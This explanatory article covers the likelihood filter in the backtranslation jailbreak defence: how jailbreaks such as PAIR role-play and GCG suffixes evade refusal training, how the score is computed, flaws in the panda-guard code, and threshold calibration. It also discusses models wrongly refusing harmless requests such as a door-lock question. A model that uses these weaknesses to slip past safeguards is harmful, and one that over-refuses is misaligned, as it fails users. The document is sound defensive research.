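# Likelihood filtering of inferred prompts in jailbreak defences

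## Inferring the request behind a response

Likelihood filtering is one step in a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. After the model produces an answer, the defence uses a language model to infer a request that could have led to it. The filter discards the inferred request if it matches the answer badly. Otherwise, the defence gives the inferred request to the original model as though a user had typed it, and if the model refuses, the user gets a refusal too. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the filter and the defence, which is called backtranslation.

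### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Developers train models to refuse, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this training with a user who asks how to embezzle money. The training data pair the question with two answers, a refusal that notes embezzlement is a felony and an answer that starts with fake expense reports. An annotator, usually a person, marks one answer as accepted and the other as rejected, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the accepted one.

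Training a model to refuse harmful requests only makes refusal more likely, and it does so most reliably for prompts that resemble the training examples. A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may therefore still answer the same request in disguise. Some attackers wrap the request in a role-play or a persuasive argument. Others append a near-gibberish string found by an optimisation algorithm, or write the whole request in cipher.

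Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work that later work still relies on. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One of their attacks tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable word. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply and has then begun an answer that does not sound like a refusal. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns language from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

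Neither explanation is settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the pair a prominent hypothesis but describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. Measurements of models' internal activity provide some newer evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the internal signal associated with refusal but leave the one associated with harmfulness intact. *HARC* (2026) likewise finds that the two signals diverge in certain layers of the models it studies, and hypothesises that certain successful jailbreaks exploit the gap. If that is right, the disguise suppresses the refusal, and the model should refuse the same request without the disguise. Persuasive prompts fit this account less well, because some of them also lowered the harmfulness signal.

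BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the international report of the same name, notes that users can still obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Backtranslation addresses rephrasing, but a split request gives it much less evidence because it examines one response at a time and each piece may look innocent.

### Tokens and probabilities

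The filter relies on four ideas from the basic theory of language models.

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word splits into several tokens, as lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. In a schematic example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next word. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" as the following word rises to 0.77. The prompt is part of the earlier tokens, so a different prompt gives different probabilities for the same answer. The model can compute the probability of each token in any answer given any prompt,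 even if it did not write the text.

A *log-probability* is the logarithm of a probability, here the natural logarithm. A certain event has a log-probability of 0, and less likely events have more negative values. For example, a probability of 0.44 becomes about −0.82, and 0.77 becomes about −0.26. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Jurafsky and Martin give this as the reason for adding log-probabilities instead. For the two words "all the", the sum is about −1.08.

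*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts a text, per token. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability. For "all the", the average log-probability is about −0.54, so the perplexity is about 1.7. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. The filter's likelihood score is an average log-probability of this kind, so the score determines the perplexity and vice versa.

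### The procedure

Wang and colleagues give each item in the procedure a letter. Leaving the filter aside for the moment, the steps are these:

1. The target model M, which is the model under defence, receives the original prompt S from the user and writes a response O. If O is already a refusal, the defence returns a fixed refusal message and stops.
2. An inference model B reads the response, without the original prompt, and guesses a request that could have led to it. The guess is the inferred prompt, S'. (Wang and colleagues call it the backtranslated prompt.)
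3. The target model receives the inferred prompt as a fresh request and writes a second answer, O'.
4. If the second answer is a refusal, the user gets the fixed refusal message. Otherwise the user gets O, the response from the first step, exactly as the target model wrote it.

The user never sees the second answer, which serves only to show whether the target model refuses the inferred prompt. The model can therefore stop after a few words, and Wang and colleagues tried a version that generates only the first 20 tokens. The user doesn't see the inferred prompt either, so they consider a weaker, cheaper model acceptable for inferring it. In their main experiments they used Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, with no extra training for the task. The defence always returns the same refusal message so that attackers can't learn anything from its wording.

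The defence uses a crude method to recognise refusals. The original version searches the text for any of 28 strings, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "unethical" and "Hello!". A good answer about tenancy law that mentions an illegal eviction would count as a refusal at the first step, before the defence had inferred a prompt. A later implementation, panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate*, looks for only three phrases in the response and four in the second answer. The two programs can therefore treat the same text differently even though they follow the same steps.

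### The instruction to the inference model

The inference model receives a short written instruction, followed by an AI assistant's response in quotation marks. The model's task is to guess the user request that the response answers. The most important sentence in the instruction is "If there are multiple possible requests, give the most harmful one". The instruction then gives a format for the guess, with a request for a cake recipe as the example, so that software can extract the guess automatically.

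Many different requests could lead to the same text. A detailed burglary plan might be a reply to a burglar or to a novelist, and an attacker will often have posed as the novelist. A neutral guess could reproduce this cover story and pass it back to the target model, which has already complied with it once. Asking for the most harmful reading of the text makes the inferred request less likely to include the cover story.

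The same sentence makes the defence worse for harmless users. Suppose someone asks how a door lock works and gets a clear explanation of pins and springs. That answer could have come from a curious question or from a request for help breaking into a house, and the instruction tells the inference model to prefer the break-in. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, because the paper's two ablation studies (experiments that change one component at a time) vary the inference model and the filter's threshold but not this sentence.

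### An example: stealing from a charity

One of the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues use in their tests asks for a plan to steal from a charity. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly queries a model and refines the prompt, turned this request into a role-play about a grand heist, with blanks for the target's details, and dictated how the answer should begin. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo responded with a plan that started with reconnaissance of the premises.

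The inference model guessed "Steal from a high-value target" from that response. The guess omits the role-play. It also omits the charity, which the attack had already removed and which couldn't be recovered from the response. Nor is the guess a very accurate description of the response, which is a plan, because it reads like an order to steal something. GPT-3.5-turbo still refused the guess as a request for help with illegal activity, and the defence returned its fixed refusal message.

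Two rival defences that start from the attacker's text failed on the same prompt because they kept its framing. SmoothLLM, which scrambles random characters in copies of the prompt, left enough of the role-play legible for the model to answer it. A paraphrasing defence reworded the prompt into smoother English but preserved the criminal role-play.

The paper also includes the charity request under GCG, an attack that keeps the plain wording and adds a string of apparent nonsense to the end. The target model this time was Vicuna-13B, and its response did mention a charity, so the inferred prompt was more specific and asked how to steal from the website of a charity or nonprofit organisation. Vicuna-13B refused it. Paraphrasing also succeeded here, because rewording the prompt removed the nonsense string. The two versions show that the inferred prompt need not match the original request, as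 long as it is harmful enough and plain enough for the target model to refuse.

### Why the defence starts from the response

The attacker controls every character of the original prompt, but the target model writes the response, so Wang and colleagues argue that a request inferred from the response should be relatively free of the attacker's tricks and harder for attackers to manipulate. Other defences try to infer the user's intent from the prompt itself. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), for instance, trains a model to identify the intent of an instruction before answering it. Unlike the inference model in backtranslation, that model still has to process the attacker's disguised prompt.

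A response is harder to manipulate than a prompt, but an attacker who controls the prompt still has a good deal of influence over the response. In the charity case, the PAIR prompt dictated the opening sentence and supplied the blanks, and both appeared in the answer. An attacker could go further and ask for the answer in cipher, and Wang and colleagues concede that their inference model may not handle attacks of that kind.

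Another argument for backtranslation is that the target model only has to respond to a prompt, which is the task it was safety-trained on. Having the model rate the harmfulness of its own response requires a separate skill that some models lack. When Wang and colleagues tried this, Llama-2 and Vicuna rated most harmless requests as unethical or illegal.

The defence depends on a stated assumption that the target model refuses *clean* harmful requests, meaning those worded plainly with no jailbreak attempt. If a model would answer a plain request for a plan to rob a charity, it will answer the inferred prompt as well, and the defence will release the harmful response. Backtranslation gives the model a second chance to apply its existing safety training, but adds no further training. The inference model must also produce a prompt that exposes the harm, because even the most cautious target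 model would answer a bland guess such as "write a project plan".

### When the guess is wrong

When the model refuses the inferred prompt, Wang and colleagues infer that the original prompt was probably harmful too, because both prompts can lead to the same response. This reasoning fails if the inferred prompt could not have led to the response, and they found that the inference model occasionally guesses a prompt that does not match the response.

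Suppose a user asks for the plot of a film about a bank robbery. The response names the characters and actors and describes how the gang gets into the vault. The inference model, which is instructed to prefer harmful readings, guesses that the user wanted a plan for robbing a bank. The target model correctly refuses to plan a robbery, so the user gets a refusal for something they never asked. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

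The likelihood filter is meant to catch such guesses. It runs between the second and third steps and computes how probable the response is, on average per token, given the inferred prompt. A target model asked to plan a robbery is unlikely to start naming actors, so the score in the film example should be low. If the score falls below a set threshold, the defence discards the inferred prompt, skips the second answer and releases the response unchecked. Wang and colleagues could apply the filter only to open models, whose token probabilities were available, so the GPT-3.5-turbo version of the charity case ran without it.

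The filter checks the inferred prompt by measuring how well it accounts for the response. The target model, not the filter, assesses harm by refusing or answering the inferred prompt.

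## Computing the score and acting on it

### The formula

The likelihood score measures how well the target model would have predicted its own response if the user had typed the inferred prompt. Wang and colleagues define it as

l = (1/N) Σ log P_M(O_i | S', O_1 … O_i-1), with i running from 1 to N.

O_i is the i-th token of the response, the bar means "given", and the subscript M means the probabilities come from the target model. The score is the average log probability that the model gives to the first N tokens of the response, with each token predicted from the inferred prompt S' and the response tokens before it. Wang and colleagues set N, the scored length, to 150 in all their experiments. They compared the score with a threshold γ of −2.0, which they picked after trying −1.0 and no filter.

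The target model wrote its response to the original prompt S, which may have been a long role-play, but the filter replaces S with the inferred prompt S' when it scores that response. The model generates no new text during scoring. It might have begun an answer to S' quite differently, but at each step the formula supplies the preceding words of the actual response and measures only how likely the next word was.

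Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens makes long and short responses comparable. At −0.9 per token, the total is −135 for 150 tokens and −13.5 for 15, although the guess fits equally well in both cases. Wang and colleagues give no rule for responses shorter than 150 tokens, but it is sensible to divide by the actual number of tokens. Dividing by 150 would give a 30-token response averaging −3.0 a score of −0.6, and the program would accept a guess that fits badly.

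### A worked example

Suppose the response begins "First melt the dark chocolate" and the inferred prompt asks for a chocolate cake recipe. Count each word as one token, and suppose the target model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given S' and the earlier tokens | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| melt | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| the | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| dark | 0.1 | −2.30 |
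| chocolate | 0.9 | −0.11 |

The log-probabilities add up to −4.71, so the average is about −0.94 and the perplexity is about 2.6. Five tokens with a probability of 0.39 each would produce the same score. A threshold of −2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token, or a perplexity of about 7.4, so this guess passes.

Nearly half of the total comes from "dark", because the model assigned higher probability to other words, such as "butter". Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a few very unlikely tokens can outweigh many likely ones.

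Now suppose the inference model had guessed a request for birthday present ideas. The probabilities might fall to 0.02 for "First", 0.001 for "melt", 0.6 for "the" and 0.05 for "dark", while "chocolate" stays at 0.9. The average log-probability is then about −2.89, and the filter discards the guess. Almost half of this score comes from "melt", which is an unlikely word in a reply about birthday presents. "Chocolate" contributes nothing to the difference between the two guesses' scores, because "dark" makes it easy to predict whatever the user asked for.

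### From text to score

A program can compute the score in five steps:

1. Put the inferred prompt into the target model's chat template as the user's turn.
2. Add the response as the assistant's turn.
3. Run the model once over the whole text.
4. Keep the log-probabilities of the response tokens and drop the rest.
5. Average the first N of them.

A chat template is the fixed format in which a chat model receives a conversation, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Wang and colleagues used the default templates in FastChat, a software library for chat models. Without the markers, the model could treat the response as a continuation of the user's message and give its tokens very different probabilities. The marker that opens the assistant's turn is part of the context and is not included in the average. A model can usually predict this marker with near certainty,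 so including it would raise the score slightly even though it isn't part of the response.

Scoring a text is much faster than generating one. To generate text, a model has to run once for every token, because it needs each token before it can predict the next. When the full text already exists, a single run (a *forward pass*) produces predictions for every position. The output at each position is a list of raw numbers called logits, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, and the program looks up the probability of the token that actually follows.

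It is easy to read the predictions from the wrong position. The model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the prediction for the first token of the response is at the last position before the response begins. *Computing log probability of an arbitrary sequence given another sequence*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, includes code that handles this correctly. To score "ice cream" as a continuation of "I like", the code joins the two sets of tokens, runs the model once, and starts reading at the last token of "I like". If it started one position later, it would compare each token with the prediction for the token after it, and even a perfectly predicted response would get a very low score.

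The forum code adds up the log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to testing models, describes the same kind of sum for scoring candidate answers to a question. The question and one answer go into the model as a single text, and only the answer's tokens count towards the total. A developer who adapts either method for the filter has to divide the sum by the number of tokens counted, or almost every long response will fall below −2.0.

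Joining the prompt and the response as text before tokenising them can also cause trouble. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, may merge the last characters of the prompt with the first characters of the response into a token that belongs to neither. MASEval, an evaluation library, avoids this by tokenising the context and the continuation separately and then joining the results. Backtranslation allows an even safer approach. The target model has just written the response, so the program can keep and score the model's exact tokens instead of converting them to text and back.

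Different software can compute different values for the same text. The forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs* discusses one such discrepancy, and one participant considers changing how vLLM, a program for running open models, computes the logarithm of the softmax. These differences change the outcome only for scores close to the threshold, but it is still better for developers to set the threshold with the software they intend to run.

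### Conditional and joint likelihood

The score uses a conditional likelihood, the probability of the response given the inferred prompt, or P(O | S'). The joint likelihood is the probability of the prompt and the response together. In log-probabilities, the two are related by

log P(S', O) = log P(S') + log P(O | S').

The extra term counts the tokens of the inferred prompt, so a joint score also depends on how predictable the guess is as a piece of text. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a response has five tokens and the inference model could have made either of two guesses:

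| | Vague guess | Specific guess |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the guess | 4 | 8 |
| Average over the guess | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| Average over the response (conditional) | −2.4 | −0.94 |
| Average over both (joint) | −1.78 | −2.52 |

With a threshold of −2.0, filtering on the conditional score keeps the specific guess and discards the vague one. Filtering on the joint score does the opposite, because the vague guess gets a higher joint score for being short and ordinary, although the response fits it badly.

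The filter only has to check whether an inferred request could plausibly have produced the response, because the inference model's task is to find the most harmful request, not the most probable one. The joint version would make sense if the task were to find the most probable request. By Bayes' rule, that is the request with the highest joint probability, since a request that people rarely make needs stronger evidence. But plain requests for burglary plans are presumably rare, and a score that penalised them for it would discard some of the guesses that the defence most needs to test.

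The difference shrinks as the response gets longer. If the response in the example had 150 tokens with the same average of −0.94, the specific guess would get a joint score of about −1.07, which still passes. The wrong calculation could therefore go unnoticed in tests on long responses and cause errors on short ones.

Some software returns both quantities. PyTorch's *vllm wrapper*, a guide to using vLLM within the PyTorch machine-learning library, lists separate log-probabilities for the prompt, the response and the full text. The filter needs the response values, because the full-text values include the prompt and averaging them gives the joint score.

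### What the defence does with the score

The score and the second answer together give four possible cases:

| | Second answer is a refusal | Second answer is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above γ** | The user gets the fixed refusal message | The user gets the response |
| **Score below γ** | The user gets the response, released unchecked | The user gets the response, released unchecked |

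In the original procedure, the target model never writes a second answer when the score is low, so the bottom row describes what it would have done.

In three of the four cases, the defence releases the response. It refuses only when the score is high and the target model refuses the inferred prompt. When the score is low, the defence releases the response even if the target model would have refused the inferred prompt. Adding the filter can therefore turn a refusal into a release, but it can't make the defence refuse anything it would otherwise have let through.

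A low score is evidence that the guessed prompt was wrong, but not that the response is safe. When the score is low, the defence releases the response, whether it is a chocolate cake recipe or a burglary plan. This favours harmless users. A more cautious design could ask the inference model for another guess before releasing the response, but that would take more computation.

Wang and colleagues state the rule differently in their text and their pseudocode (an outline of the program). The text discards a guess when its score is below γ, whereas the pseudocode also discards it when the two are equal. This hardly matters, since an average of 150 log-probabilities will almost never equal −2.0 exactly. A more serious difference is that the pseudocode compares γ with the probability P(O | S') instead of the average log-probability. A probability is never negative, so with γ at −2.0 a filter copied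 literally from the pseudocode would never discard anything, and the formula in the text is therefore the one to use.

### Scoring only after a refusal

Since the score matters only after a refusal, a program can check for a refusal before computing the score. It gives the inferred prompt to the target model and generates just enough of the second answer to recognise a refusal. If the model does not refuse, the program sends the user the response without computing a score. If the model refuses, the program computes the score and sends the refusal message only if the score is above the threshold.

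The two orders give the same result in all four cases in the table. A model whose output is partly random may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, but this affects both orders equally.

The reverse order makes sense only if the second answer is short. Wang and colleagues timed a version that stops the second answer after 20 tokens, although they kept the original order. On 80 harmless prompts, Vicuna-13B took an average of 41.6 seconds per prompt with no defence, 86.9 seconds with a full second answer and 49.9 seconds with the short one. Stopping early cut the added time from about 45 seconds to about 8, including the time to infer the prompt.

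The short version was almost as effective. Against the GCG attack, its defence success rate (the share of attacks that end without a harmful answer) was 96%, compared with 98% for the full version, a difference of one of the 50 harmful requests in the test. The saving depends on the model refusing in its opening words, as many do. A model that opens with a polite paragraph before refusing would need more than 20 tokens.

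Whether the reverse order saves anything depends on how often each step would be unnecessary. Let s be the cost of scoring, a the cost of the short second answer, p the share of guesses that pass the filter and r the share of inferred prompts that the target model refuses. The average costs are then:

- original order: s + p·a
- reverse order: a + r·s

The reverse order uses fewer resources when (1 − r)·s is greater than (1 − p)·a. Suppose the model refuses 5% of inferred prompts, and the second answer takes ten times the resources of scoring, which is plausible because 20 tokens take about 20 runs of the model and scoring takes one. The reverse order then saves computation only if the filter would discard fewer than about 9.5% of the guesses. If scoring takes as many resources as the second answer, perhaps because it runs on a separate machine, the limit rises to 95%. So the order may make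 little difference for a model on one's own hardware, but the reverse order is clearly better for a slow or expensive scoring service.

The reverse order also lets a developer count the harmful responses that the filter releases. Every score is for a guess that the target model refused, so the developer can review the low-scoring guesses and check whether the responses behind them were harmful. The original order doesn't show whether the target model would have refused the guesses that the filter discarded.

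### How panda-guard implements the filter

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework for testing jailbreak attacks and defences against one another. Its code includes a version of backtranslation that cites Wang and colleagues, gives the inference model the same instruction, and keeps their threshold of −2.0 as the default. Several details differ from the published method, and some of them change what the score means.

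The largest difference from the original formula is that the probabilities come from the inference model, P_B, which guessed the prompt, rather than from the target model, P_M. The two scores are identical when one model does both jobs, as in the experiment on which Wang and colleagues based their threshold, where Vicuna-13B was both the target and the inference model. When the models differ, the score measures how well the inference model predicts the target model's writing. Even a perfectly accurate guess might then score poorly because the inference model assigns a low probability to the target model's style.

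In their benchmark, Shen and colleagues use one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the agent for the defence mechanisms and test them on 49 target models from many developers. Using the same agent makes comparisons between defences fairer. For the likelihood filter, however, it would mean applying the same −2.0 threshold to text from dozens of different models, using probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B rather than from the model that wrote the text, except when Llama-3.1-8B is also the target. A practical advantage is that the filter can work even when the target model's probabilities are unavailable.

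The scored length is also different. The function that applies the threshold passes the inferred prompt and the whole response to evaluate_log_likelihood() and averages every value in the list returned. The list is named avg_log_likelihood, although the averaging happens on the next line. The threshold function does not cut the list at 150 tokens. It also does not remove the inferred prompt's tokens, so the score is conditional only if evaluate_log_likelihood() returns values for the response alone. A developer can check this for a given model by comparing the length of the list with the number of tokens in the response. If the list is longer by about the length of the prompt, the score is joint.

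panda-guard sends only the last message of a conversation to the target model, without the earlier turns or any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If a user had been working on a cover letter and then typed "make it shorter", the model would answer without having seen the letter. The framework doesn't impose this on every defence, since the batch mode in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm* copies the whole conversation and replaces only the last message. Omitting the history does make the score more consistent, because the model writes the response without the conversation and the filter then scores it without the conversation too. Anyone who restored the history when generating the response would also have to decide whether to include it in the score.

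The code that extracts the guess is fragile. The inference model should reply with the word "Request", a colon and the guess in double square brackets. The program looks for a colon, and if there is none, the guess becomes an empty string. If there is one, it takes everything after the *last* colon, up to the end of that line. Some ordinary replies therefore go wrong:

- If the request is "Write an essay: the history of locks", only "the history of locks" survives.
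- If the inference model puts the request on a new line after the colon, the guess is empty.
- If it adds a note at the end with a colon in it, the program takes the text of the note as the guess.

An inference model with safety training may also refuse to guess, for example when it is given a burglary plan and asked for the most harmful possible request. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" contains no colon, so the program would record an empty guess for a response that should be checked.

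The program handles an empty guess like any other. It computes the likelihood of the response after an empty user message and compares it with the threshold. If the score is low, the program releases the response unchecked. If the score is high, it sends the target model an empty message. A reply such as "Hello! How can I help you today?" leads to a release, while "I'm sorry, your message appears to be empty" counts as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry". The outcome then depends on how the target model words its reply, regardless of whether the original request was harmful. A simple improvement would be to detect the empty guess and query the inference model again.

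An optional setting, off by default, sends the user the second answer instead of the response. With this setting on, a guess that passes the filter determines what the user reads, so even a slightly inaccurate guess can lead to an answer to the wrong question.

The code comments are misleading about the filter's purpose. One describes the setting as a "Threshold for determining the likelihood of harmful prompts", and another presents the filter as a way to prevent harmful content. The code stores the test result as is_reasonable, a name much closer to the original idea. Someone who trusted the comments might raise the threshold to make the system safer, but the filter would then discard more guesses, and more responses would reach users unchecked.

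Wang and colleagues also released a library of jailbreak defences and separate code for reproducing their experiments. Anyone who wants to match their published results should start from the reproduction code and confirm there which model computes the score and what happens to responses shorter than 150 tokens.

### Access to log-probabilities

The filter needs log-probabilities for text that the developer supplies, namely the original answer, given the inferred prompt. Many services return log-probabilities only for text that the model generates. If a developer sends the inferred prompt to such a service, the model writes a new answer and the service reports how likely each word of that new answer was.

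The score is easy to compute with an open model, because anyone who runs the model can read its output at every position. The Hugging Face forum code does this directly, and MASEval provides a scorer for models in the Hugging Face format. For vLLM, PyTorch's guide lists the setting prompt_logprobs, which returns log-probabilities for the prompt. In vLLM, "prompt" means all the text the program receives, so the developer submits the inferred prompt and the response together and keeps only the values for the response.

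NVIDIA's guide requires a "completions" endpoint for all its tests that use log-probabilities. An endpoint is an address to which a program sends requests. A completions endpoint continues plain text, while a chat endpoint takes a list of messages and writes the next one. With a completions endpoint, the developer has to apply the chat template by hand because the server treats the input as ordinary text.

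Commercial services are a less dependable option. eli5's *OpenAI*, a documentation page for a tool that explains model outputs, shows how to request log-probabilities from OpenAI's chat service and colour each word of the answer accordingly. Those values describe the generated answer, so they don't supply the score. A testing framework may also support a provider without being able to get the score from it. PandaGuard's *panda_guard package* lists modules for Claude, Gemini and OpenAI alongside ones for Hugging Face, Ollama, SGLang and vLLM, and Shen and colleagues describe evaluate_log_likelihood() as part of the common interface, but a module can only pass on the values that the provider returns. A service can be tested by sending it a known sentence and checking whether the reply contains a log-probability for each token in that sentence.

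A program can get a score, though clumsily, from some services that report only generated tokens. The service must let the developer supply the beginning of the assistant's answer and must list the most likely next tokens. The program then asks for one token at a time, adding the real response token after each request, so scoring 150 tokens would take 150 requests. The method fails whenever the real token is missing from the list, and the missing tokens would be the improbable ones that lower the score most.

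The companies that own closed models face none of these obstacles because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they have full access to their models and could apply the filter. An outside developer can score the responses with an open model, as panda-guard's design allows, but needs to choose a new threshold for that combination of models.

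## Choosing the threshold

The threshold γ sets how badly an inferred prompt may fit the response before the defence ignores it. Like the score, γ converts to a geometric mean probability per token, about one in seven at the published setting of −2.0.

| γ | Typical probability per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 20.1 |
| −2.0 | 0.135 | 7.4 |
| −1.5 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| −1.0 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
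| −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

Each increase of 1 in γ requires the tokens to be about 2.7 times as probable on average. The typical probability may not be close to that of any actual token. If half the tokens in a response have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.02, the typical probability is about 0.13. The score is then −2.01, and the guess narrowly fails a threshold of −2.0.

### The published experiment

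Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the filter with Vicuna-13B as both the target and the inference model. For harmful prompts, they used PAIR to disguise 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions. They ran this attack against the undefended model, so it could not adapt to the defence. For harmless prompts, they used the 80 in MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10.

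| Setting | Defence success rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Backtranslation, no filter | 94% | 6.11 |
| Backtranslation, γ = −2.0 | 94% | 6.34 |
| Backtranslation, γ = −1.0 | 90% | 6.40 |

Without the filter, backtranslation lowers quality by 0.69 points. A threshold of −2.0 recovers 0.23 of those points (a third), and −1.0 recovers 0.29 (about 42%), so most of the loss remains at either setting. The filter cannot prevent some of this loss, because the string search for refusals can reject a harmless answer at the first step.

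These differences are easier to judge as numbers of refused prompts. Suppose GPT-4 gives a wrongful refusal the lowest rating, 1, and would have given the normal answer 6.8. Each refusal then lowers the total rating by 5.8 points, so an average drop of 0.69 across 80 prompts amounts to nine or ten refusals. The filter would reduce that to about six with a threshold of −2.0 and to between five and six with a threshold of −1.0. On this rough estimate, the two thresholds differ by less than one refused prompt, and ordinary variation in GPT-4's ratings could easily produce such a gap.

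Wang and colleagues chose −2.0 because quality was only 0.06 points lower than at −1.0, while the success rate was 94% instead of 90%. They concluded that −2.0 already removes most of the unreasonable guesses. It achieves about four fifths of the improvement that −1.0 does, but "most" is hard to verify because the experiment doesn't show how many unreasonable guesses still pass at −1.0.

### How much 50 requests can show

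With 50 requests, 94% is 47 successes and 90% is 45, so the case for −2.0 over −1.0 rests on a difference of two requests. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for percentages from small samples, is about 84% to 98% for 47 successes and 79% to 96% for 45.

The overlap slightly understates what the experiment can show, because both thresholds were tested on the same attack prompts. If the responses and guesses were also the same, raising γ could only release more responses, so only the size of the change would be in doubt. Two extra failures in 50 is 4%, with an interval from about 1% to 13%. The success rate is 94% with and without the filter at −2.0, but by the same reasoning, no extra failures in 50 is compatible with a true loss in detection of up to about 7%.

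Another pair of results in the paper gives an idea of how much the numbers vary. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. With Vicuna-13B in both roles, the success rate against AutoDAN is 96% in the table of main results but 92% in the table comparing inference models, although the described settings are the same. Whatever its cause, this discrepancy is two requests, as large as the difference that decided the threshold.

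Wang and colleagues also chose γ on data that they reused for their main results, where the 94% and the 6.34 for the chosen threshold reappear as the results for Vicuna-13B. Picking the best of several settings on the test data tends to inflate the final figures. The effect is probably small here because they compared only three settings, but the main results can't serve as an independent check on γ. The other attacks used the same 50 requests, and they compared thresholds only on Vicuna-13B.

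The experiment reasonably supports filtering at −2.0 on Vicuna-13B over not filtering. It is much weaker evidence for choosing −2.0 over −1.0, and it does not show whether −1.5 would have been better than both.

### What a harmful release costs

A success rate and a quality rating have no common unit, so a developer choosing between two thresholds does better to count mistakes. Suppose a service moves γ from −2.0 to −1.0, and over a month the change avoids 50 wrongful refusals but releases 4 more harmful answers. The change is worthwhile only if one harmful release is less bad than 50 / 4 = 12.5 wrongful refusals. A team that considers one released burglary plan as bad as a hundred refused cake recipes should stay at −2.0. If the harmful answers are mostly crude jokes, the team may reasonably prefer −1.0.

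The general rule is to raise the threshold when

cost of one release / cost of one wrongful refusal < refusals avoided / extra releases.

The right-hand side depends on the traffic as well as the filter. If the same service received twice as many attacks, the change would release 8 more harmful answers, and the break-even point would fall to 6.25.

The published figures are too imprecise to settle this comparison. On the rough estimate above, moving the threshold from −2.0 to −1.0 avoids refusing about 1% of harmless prompts but lets through another 4% of attacks. With 100 harmless requests for every attack, the change breaks even if letting one attack through is as bad as refusing about 26 harmless requests. But the true loss of detection could be anywhere from 1% to 13%, which puts the break-even point between about 8 and 94 refusals, even before allowing for uncertainty in the quality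 ratings.

Some developers use a summary statistic instead of explicitly weighing the harm from each kind of error. *AlignTree* (2025), which presents a different jailbreak defence, selects thresholds by the F-beta score. This score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the defence flags), and β sets how much weight recall gets. The score is convenient, but precision depends on the proportion of attacks in the test data. A threshold tuned on data in which half the prompts are attacks may be a poor choice for a service where one request in a thousand is an attack.

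### A calibration procedure

Anyone who uses the filter on a new model needs to set γ from that model's own scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the defence without the filter on a large set of harmless prompts and a large set of jailbreak prompts. Keep only the cases where the target model refused the inferred prompt.
2. Compute the likelihood score for each remaining case, and plot the harmless and the jailbroken cases as two separate distributions.
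3. Decide what share of the jailbroken cases the filter may release.
4. Choose the highest γ that stays within that share.
5. Check the result on cases that played no part in the choice.
6. Repeat the procedure after any change to the scoring model, the chat template or the scored length N.

Keeping only the refused guesses means that collecting enough harmless cases takes many prompts. If the target model refuses 5% of the prompts inferred from harmless conversations, 200 usable cases require 4,000 harmless prompts. For the jailbroken cases, someone has to confirm that the response was harmful, and automatic judges are not always reliable. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 answers that the judge from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, had marked as harmful, and found that only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

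In the plot, the jailbroken cases should mostly have high scores, because the guess accurately describes the response. The harmless cases should have low scores, because a harmful guess usually matches a harmless response poorly. If there is a gap between the two distributions, γ should be set within it. If they overlap, any threshold will misclassify some cases, and if they coincide, no threshold will help.

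Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has 200 jailbroken and 200 harmless cases and will accept losing up to 3% of detections. If the developer sets γ to the sixth-lowest score among the jailbroken cases, −1.72, the filter releases the five jailbroken cases below it, or 2.5%. If 118 of the harmless cases also score below −1.72, the filter prevents 59% of the wrongful refusals. The developer should set the 3% limit before looking at the plot, since seeing how many refusals a slightly larger loss would prevent makes it tempting to raise the limit.

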